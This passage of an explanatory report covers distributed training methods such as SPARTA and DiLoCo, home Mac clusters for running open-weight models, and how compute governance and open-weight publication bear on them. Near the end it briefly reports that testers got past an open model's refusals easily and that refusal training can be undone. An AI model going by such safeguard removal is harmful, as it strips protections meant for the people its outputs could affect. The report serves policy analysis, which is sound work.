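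In December 2024 EXO Labs tried SPARTA on NanoGPT, a small language model with 124 million weights. With two nodes (machines in the training run), SPARTA performed about as well as full synchronization. The company also ran two, four and eight nodes exchanging 0.5 percent of the weights. In that setting, the correlation between the copies' weights reached 0.9 after about 1,000 steps. By then weights had gone through a mean of about five rounds of averaging, and fewer than 1 percent had gone through none.

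The company then made the exchanges less frequent, using four nodes. The model got only slightly worse at intervals of up to 20 steps, but training became unstable at much longer intervals. Exchanging 0.5 percent every 20 steps cuts the data sent 4,000-fold. To measure quality, the team averaged all the copies into one model, which requires a full transfer. A real run would need that transfer only once, at the end.

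Selecting weights layer by layer worked better than random selection in some experiments. The company also suggested exchanging a larger share of the weights at first and reducing it once the copies agree. SPARTA improved DiLoCo when the team used it to exchange small shares of the weights between DiLoCo's full synchronizations.

*Improving the Efficiency of Distributed Training Using Sparse Parameter Averaging* (Beton, Reed and colleagues, 2025), a paper by five members of the team, is mainly about this combination. They presented it as a talk at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The machines shared as little as 0.05 percent of the weights at each step, without waiting for the exchange to finish. This let them go 100 times longer between DiLoCo's full synchronizations, with no extra running time and better results than DiLoCo alone. Beton and colleagues also found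 that SPARTA acts as a regularizer, which helps keep the model from fitting its training data too closely, and that it allows larger training steps, which speed up learning.

SPARTA adds traffic of its own, so synchronizing 100 times less often reduces total data by less than a factor of 100. Sharing 0.05 percent of the model at every step adds up to a full copy every 2,000 steps. If DiLoCo alone synchronized every 500 steps and the combination every 50,000, total traffic would fall about fourfold. The larger benefit is that the long pauses for synchronization become rare.

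EXO Labs also credits federated learning, the study of how to train models across many devices without collecting their data in one place, as a source of the idea. Ajanthan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fournier and colleagues alongside the company's paper.

### Simulated machines and real memory

EXO Labs' *Accelerating distributed AI research with EXO Gym* introduced a free simulator that trains a model across several virtual nodes on one computer, so much of this research does not need a real cluster. The company argued that few people had studied methods like DiLoCo because real distributed networks are hard to maintain. In an early example, an image-recognition model needed 6,000 steps to reach a given loss on one node, and fewer than 4,000 on two nodes using DiLoCo. EXO Labs called this result promising but "far from conclusive".

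The simulator starts a separate process for each node. Ordinary training code ends each step with a call to the optimizer. According to Ecosyste.ms' *EXO Gym*, a copy of the project's documentation, each node instead calls a "strategy", code that determines how the weights change and what the nodes send each other. A researcher can therefore compare SPARTA, DiLoCo and full synchronization by changing the strategy, without changing the model or data.

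A paper at a workshop of ICML, another leading conference, very likely describes the same software under a different name. *ABC Gym* presents an open-source library that has the same "Strategy" classes and also runs virtual workers on a single workstation. Its experiments reproduced published DiLoCo results on language models, extended the method to image models and tried SPARTA with a range of shares. The abstract does not mention EXO Gym, so the connection is inferred from the matching design.

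A simulator can show whether a training method still works when the nodes exchange less data. It is less useful for predicting how the method will perform over real connections, where machines differ, links fail and people switch off their computers. EXO Labs planned to test the winners of an EXO Gym competition on eight Mac minis and then in data centers, and it ended the SPARTA post by announcing a run on 48 Mac minis.

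Adding Mac minis does not let SPARTA train a larger model, because every machine has to hold the whole model. Training also takes much more memory than inference. With common settings, the weights, their gradients (the directions in which to adjust them) and the optimizer's records take about 16 bytes per weight, not counting working data. The 7-billion-weight model in the example would need 112 GB on each machine. Mac minis with 64 GB each can train a model of at most about 4 billion weights, whether the cluster has eight machines or 48.

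### Pluralis and consumer graphics cards

Pluralis Research, a company that trains models on other people's machines, has since taken SPARTA much further. It first used the method to help correct drift between copies of a model. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a run in which more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards trained a 7.5-billion-weight model. The nodes mainly exchanged compressed gradients, but these exchanges often failed, and some nodes exchanged data with only a tenth of their peers. Averaging with SPARTA every five steps helped bring the drifting copies back together.

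In January 2026 Ajanthan and colleagues, who also work at Pluralis, made the averaging fully asynchronous. While an average is on its way, each machine takes several more training steps, and overwriting its weights with the old average would erase that progress. To prevent this, they estimate how far the weights have moved in the meantime and add that to the average. Their method matched fully synchronous training on models of up to 1 billion weights while exchanging 5 percent of the weights.

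Pluralis then used a simpler correction in a public run from 14 May to 23 June 2026, described by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*:

new value = current value + (group average − value the machine sent)

The model, Pluralis-8B, has 8.6 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Over the 40 days, 330 contributor nodes took part, most of them consumer graphics cards, joining and leaving throughout. Every 20 steps, nodes holding the same part of the model averaged 5 percent of its weights, so each weight was averaged once every 400 steps.

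The run also avoided SPARTA's memory limit by dividing the model into seven pipeline stages, with each node holding only one. This adds traffic, because the stages must pass along results for every token. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the results total 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send over a 200-megabit-per-second line. Pluralis designed the model so that about 51 numbers per token are enough to reconstruct the full 5,120 exactly, which cuts the traffic about a hundredfold.

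Avraham and colleagues report that the model's final loss was close to that of a conventional training run, and that the network processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of Nvidia's H100 data-center chips. This is the best evidence so far that SPARTA's basic idea works outside the laboratory. But the run was only partly decentralized, because Pluralis operated about 44 nodes itself, including all of those for the first and last stages, and only its nodes calculated the averages. Contributors also needed a connection of at least 200 megabits per second, twice the speed of the home line in EXO Labs' example.

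The amount of arithmetic is also an obstacle for Macs. The run took about 3 × 10²² operations. At full nominal speed, one M4 Max would need 29 years to do that many, and 48 would need about seven months.

### The largest models trained over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest run of this kind at the time of its publication in March 2026. The run used much more powerful hardware to train a 72-billion-weight model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone could join, but Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips. At 16 bytes per weight, training a model of this size takes more than 1.1 TB of memory, far more than any home graphics card has.

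Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo, a descendant of DiLoCo. Participants train alone for 30 steps, then send only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, at 2 bits each. They keep a record of the changes they left out and add them to later rounds. SPARTA selects weights at random and keeps no such record. Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo on a 512-million-weight model and found that its loss was within 0.01 of that of full synchronization, while it sent about 900 times less data. They did not include SPARTA in the comparison, so it remains unclear which method is better.

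Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data center on nearly twice as many tokens, scored 65.6 percent. Earlier models trained over the internet scored much lower. INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, scored 32.7 percent, and Consilience, with 40 billion, scored 24.2 percent, no better than guessing among four answers. Covenant-72B is still far behind the frontier models of 2026.

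Hugging Face's *Covenant-72B*, the model's description page, gives more than 20 participants, while BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives more than 70, which may include everyone who took part at any point. Even 70 participants with eight chips each would have only 560 chips, compared with the 16,384 H100s that Meta used to train its 405-billion-weight Llama 3 model. In April 2026 BlockEden.xyz reported plans for a trillion-weight run on the same network.

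## What home clusters mean for open models and compute governance

Compute governance, the regulation of AI through the hardware it needs, relies on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of data-center chips. A government that knows who owns those chips knows roughly who can build the most capable models. Home clusters do little to change that, because they are far too slow to train such models. But once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run it on a home cluster, which no regulator tracks.

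### Why regulators look at chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which later work builds on, argues that computing power, or compute, is easier to govern than the other things AI developers need, data and algorithms. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. Large groups of chips are detectable because they fill buildings and draw a lot of electricity. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a seller or a government can keep them from a particular buyer. Their work is quantifiable in operations, and only a few companies can design and make them.

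Training thresholds are one tool that follows from this. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must carry out safety evaluations. California's SB 53 sets transparency and incident-reporting duties for developers who use more than 10²⁶. Export controls limit which countries can buy advanced chips. Governments can also require reports from the owners of large data centers. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes a US executive order, and a rule proposed under it, that covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. The order lapsed in January 2025. Together, four Mac Studios with M3 Ultra chips reach about a millionth of that speed.

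Sastry and colleagues deliberately excluded small machines. They used "AI chips" to mean data-center chips, and they recommended that governments exempt small-scale computing because compute governance can threaten personal privacy. A home cluster would also be hard to govern in the same way as a data center, since four Mac Studios draw less than 450 watts and anyone can buy them in a shop. The supply chain would be easier to control because Apple is the only supplier of Macs. A government could in theory order Apple to limit their memory or stop them from working together, but that would restrict a general-purpose computer that people also buy for tasks such as video editing.

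### Enough memory to run a model, too little speed to train one

The four M3 Ultra machines that Geerling tested together perform about 104 trillion operations per second. By Rahman's figures, one Nvidia H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second and has 80 GB of memory. The cluster therefore has about a tenth of one H100's speed, but its 1.5 TB of memory equals that of about 19 H100s.

The table shows how long the cluster, running at full speed, would take to reach each training limit. Three of the limits come from a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists the treaty's thresholds.

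| Limit | Operations | Time for four Mac Studios |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI treaty: monitoring of training | 10²² | 3 years |
| MIRI treaty: ban on further training of an existing model | 10²³ | 30 years |
| MIRI treaty: ban on all training | 10²⁴ | 300 years |
| EU AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3,000 years |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 years |

Real training would be slower, and at 16 bytes per weight, the cluster's memory could hold a model of at most 96 billion weights during training. Home clusters are probably also falling further behind. According to a United Nations advisory brief (2025), the compute required for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

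Running a model takes far less computation than training one. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take the cluster about 1,300 years. The same cluster runs the finished model at about 30 tokens per second. Each token takes about 64 billion operations, two for each of the 32 billion weights in use, so a year of nonstop output takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 1/165,000 of the EU threshold. Even if lawmakers extended the threshold to inference and lowered it a thousandfold, the cluster would take more than a century to reach it.

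Kimi K2 Thinking, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were also trained with less compute than the EU threshold, so several of the models that people most want to run at home fall outside the Act's compute-based presumption.

Counting operations works better for data centers because the ratio of memory to speed is fairly steady across their chips. An operator with enough H100s to hold a trillion-weight model also has a great deal of processing power. Macs can hold the same model with far less. For every trillion operations per second, an H100 has 0.08 GB of memory and the Mac cluster has almost 15 GB, more than 180 times as much.

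MIRI's treaty would also require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Matching that power would take about 610 M3 Ultra Macs, which would have cost roughly $5 million even in the cheaper 256 GB version. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, found that a well-funded developer could in principle get around such rules by spreading training over many small sites. He points out that every cluster threshold so far is based only on computing power, and proposes adding a memory threshold of 1,280 GB, the combined memory of 16 H100s.

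Four Mac Studios have more memory than that, but the proposal counts only high-bandwidth memory, the type used in data-center AI chips, which Macs don't use. If the limit counted all memory, it would cover the four-Mac cluster and many ordinary database servers, but not two 512 GB Macs, which are enough to run Meta's Muse Spark Open. Rahman's limit is meant to make secret training more expensive, and it could do that without affecting home inference.

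### Rules for running models

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary code for frontier developers, and finds that none of them attaches any duty to inference. Ansari considers this a growing gap, because developers can make up for less training by letting a model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. In one illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations takes only 10²⁴ with enough extra computation at run time.

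Ansari then rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that large providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them commercially. One proposal is for cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks do. But these ratings are for models that commercial providers serve, and Ansari treats local use as a gap in their coverage. On a home cluster the owner is the provider, so there is no company in between to keep records or cut off access.

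The owner can still choose to keep records. Cascadia, the system that Parij and colleagues built to pool office PCs with Intel chips, attaches a signed receipt to each answer and keeps a log that is hard to alter without being noticed. An employer could use these records to see how staff use a local model, but they would not help if the owner were misusing it.

The obvious alternative would be to inspect private homes, but few governments would want to try it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, but it predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Home computers are a different case, but inspecting them would be at least as unpopular.

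Even MIRI's proposed treaty does not try to stop people from using today's models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to halt dangerous progress while "preserving access to current, safe AI applications". It would deal with home use of dangerous models indirectly, by preventing anyone from training them. This approach is consistent, but it depends on a US- and Chinese-led coalition that does not exist.

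Ordinary law also still applies. Fraud committed with a home model is illegal, for example, though investigators have no provider logs to request. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that compute-based rules offer few ways to control small open-weight models on consumer hardware, but notes that rules about the final system and its use may still cover some cases.

### How much exo itself changes

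Exo is one of many programs for local AI, and several others can also link machines.

| Program | Use of several machines |
|---|---|
| exo | Finds machines automatically and splits a model by layers or within layers; works best on Macs |
| llama.cpp | Splits a model by layers; the user lists the machines by hand |
| Petals | Splits a model across volunteers' Nvidia cards over the internet |
| Ollama, LM Studio | Run a model on one computer |
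| MLX | Apple's library for developers; splits models across Macs |
| Harbor | Apple's planned app for linking Macs over Thunderbolt 5 |

Petals users don't need expensive hardware of their own, but their data passes through strangers' machines, so they lose the privacy that draws many people to local AI. Ollama and LM Studio are easier to set up than a cluster and are enough for any model that fits on one computer.

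Hardware makers are now doing much of the same work as EXO Labs. Parij and colleagues mention a guide from AMD for running a trillion-weight model on four of its desktop machines with llama.cpp, and Nvidia explains how to link two or four DGX Sparks. Apple ran Muse Spark Open on linked Mac Studios without exo. Apple's Harbor app would compete with exo directly, though AppleInsider's *Apple's 'Harbor' app will make running local AI across multiple Macs trivial* (2026) describes it as still in development. Guwallius reports in *Apple-bolag testar ny app som gör din Mac till en ai-server* (2026) that Apple's subsidiary Claris built Harbor, and that its main advantage over Ollama and LM Studio is that it makes connecting several Macs easy.

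If EXO Labs closed tomorrow, people could still run very large models at home with somewhat more effort, and Exo's code would remain available under its open license. Exo probably sped up progress by making clusters simple and showing that they were useful, though it is hard to say how much of Apple's later work it influenced. The wider set of tools matters much more than Exo alone, because together these tools let a person with money and moderate skill run each new open-weight model.

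Rented hardware matters even more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open models on simulated cyberattacks that used up to 100 million tokens each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that such a run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. The $40,000 that a Mac cluster costs would pay for about 870 runs with GLM-5.2 or more than 33,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cluster would also be slow, taking almost four days to write just a tenth of those 100 million tokens at 30 tokens per second.

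A criminal who wants an open model today has little reason to buy Macs. A home cluster does offer more secrecy than a rented service. A company that hosts a model can read the prompts and close accounts. A company that rents out bare chips may not see the prompts, but it usually knows who is paying. With a home cluster, there is no provider to see the prompts or identify the user. That secrecy would matter more if governments began to require identity checks for cloud customers, since home hardware would then be one of the few ways to avoid them.

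### How far behind the frontier

The risk from home use depends on how good the available models are. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. In October 2025, it had estimated the gap at about three months.

For hacking skills, the lag looks somewhat longer. On AISI's 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before it. AISI regards this second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025, AISI had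 measured a lag of six to ten months.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but still well behind the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer result, from October 2026, that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The range of four to seven months seems fairly reliable as a description of the past. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

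Even with a lag of a few months, open models can do serious harm. In the same list, Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 created working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

The next delay is between a model's release and its use at home. People with a large enough cluster hardly have to wait. Muse Spark Open ran on linked Macs the day Meta released it. Everyone else waits longer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers often tune small models for particular tests. Combined with the four-month estimate, this suggests that the owner of a $40,000 cluster is perhaps two to eight months ahead of someone with a gaming card. That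 lead is useful to a business or a researcher, but it hardly changes who can eventually get a given capability.

Home clusters may also have trouble keeping up with the growing size of open models. DeepSeek V3 had 671 billion weights in December 2024, and in July 2026 Tunguz gave the size of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion, about four times as many. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 TB, which leaves almost no room for working data on the cluster that Geerling tested. Four of the new 512 GB Mac Studios would hold it comfortably, for about $89,000 in total.

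### Should developers publish the weights?

People who worry about open weights stress that publication is permanent. A closed provider can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw a model. AISI points out that developers lose all of these options when they publish the weights, because copies can circulate on private machines. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is one of the few protections that remain after release, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, and the testers got past the refusals fairly easily.

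Compute limits would not prevent this kind of tampering. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training. For Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 percent would be 4.2 × 10²² operations, which is below even the limit on further training in MIRI's treaty.

AISI also describes benefits of open models. Organizations can host an open model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or retire it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

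The two sides disagree most directly about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both arguments can be true, but of different defenders. A technology company can start using a new model immediately, while a hospital with old software and a small IT staff is likely to face the new attacks first.

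The months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent are valuable because defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses. The best time for a safety check is before the open model's weights are published, because nothing done to home hardware afterward can recall them. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed frontier models for cyber risk but, according to The Next Web, did not cover open ones as of August 2026.

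Defenders of open weights also warn about concentrated power. Mark Zuckerberg told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others raise. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reports that he wants to put AI "in everybody's hands". Meta has a commercial interest in this view, but the worry is reasonable. Cheema makes a similar argument for home hardware.

However, owning the hardware gives people no say over which models exist. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the cost of running trained models has fallen dramatically, while the infrastructure for advanced training has become more concentrated. People with home clusters depend on a small number of companies, mostly in China, to keep giving away models that are very expensive to train. Meta stopped releasing weights for a time before resuming in 2026. If the others stopped too, owners could keep the models they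 had already downloaded, but at the current pace those models would be well behind new ones within a year.
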